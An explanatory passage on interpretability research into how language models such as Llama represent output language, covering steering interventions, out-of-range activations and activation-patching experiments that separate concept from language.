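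Several different sets of units can successfully steer the output language. In the same version of Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE neurons spread over many layers and a DiffMean vector at one layer each switch the language most of the time, so they cannot both be the only place where the model stores it. The two interventions may still not be independent, because they may end up adding much the same direction. Comparing the changes they produce in the residual stream at a late layer would show how similar they are.

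### Activations that do not occur naturally

An intervention can also work through a mechanism that the model does not use on ordinary text. Suppose that Japanese text usually moves the residual stream 1 unit along some direction, and that a neuron in a later layer promotes Japanese tokens but activates only when the shift exceeds 3 units. Steering by 5 units will then produce Japanese through that neuron, even though it is inactive when the model writes Japanese without steering. Successful steering therefore does not show how the model normally produces Japanese.

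Many interventions push activations outside their natural range. Language arithmetic roughly doubles a Japanese neuron's activation once the answer has begun in Japanese, and the "fallback" experiment used gate values that no input could produce. The best DiffMean setting for Llama in *CLaS-Bench* added five times the average difference between languages, although adding the difference once worked nearly as well in early layers.

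Keeping every value within its usual range does not fully solve the problem. Kojima and colleagues set each neuron to its median on text in the target language. Each median is a normal value for its neuron, but the model does not normally hold 2,000 neurons at their medians on every token. A better method copies activations from another run of the model, because those values occurred together on a real text. They can still be inconsistent with the activations around them, but they are much closer to what the model normally computes.

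### Changing the language and keeping the concept

The strongest evidence that models represent language separately comes from this kind of copying, known as activation patching. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama 2 7B on two word-translation prompts, each with five examples. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the residual-stream vector of the last token from the first prompt into the second, at one layer at a time:

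| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 17 | "Book" in Italian |

Intervening in the middle range of layers changed the output language but not the concept. The model seems to determine the output language first and the concept a few layers later.

To change the concept but keep the language, they copied the vectors at the last token of the word to be translated, from a given layer through all later ones. This worked when they started at any layer up to 15, and the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

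The model answered with the Italian "limone", which rules out some narrower explanations of what the copied vector does. If the vector had only favoured Latin letters, the French "citron" would have been an obvious answer, since it was already in the prompt. A vector that only favoured common Italian words would not have singled out "limone". A vector that raised the scores of all Italian tokens could still explain the result, because later layers would add the concept and the Italian word for "lemon" would then score highest.

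Dumas and colleagues also asked whether the concept is independent of language. If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging the vectors for "book" over several languages should preserve the concept:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The researchers averaged vectors from five source prompts with different input and output languages. They argue that if concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a confusing mixture. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely than with a single source prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same language pair brought no such gain. Averaging over languages also improved results for Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. The models could also write a definition of the concept from averaged vectors, about as well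 as when they saw the word itself.

This is convincing evidence that the languages share a large part of each concept. It doesn't show that concept and language are fully independent, because an average would also work if every language added a small distortion to a common core. The study used simple words that most languages have, and Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex or culture-specific concepts might behave differently. The order in which the concept and the language enter may also depend on the task. They cite work by Fierro and colleagues on factual recall, in which the order was reversed.

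The experiments copied all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so they also do not identify which units encode the language. The output language was already present at layer 12, while about half of LLaMA-2 7B's LAPE neurons are in layers 17 to 28 by Tang and colleagues' count. Those later neurons may act on a language that is already set, for instance by promoting the right tokens. Copying only the LAPE neurons' activations from the Italian prompt, first up to layer 16 and then in the later layers, would test this. If copying the early activations changed the output from the Chinese word for "lemon" to "limone", the early neurons would be good candidates for representing the language. If only the later activations had this effect, the later neurons would seem more likely to help produce text in the language than to represent it.
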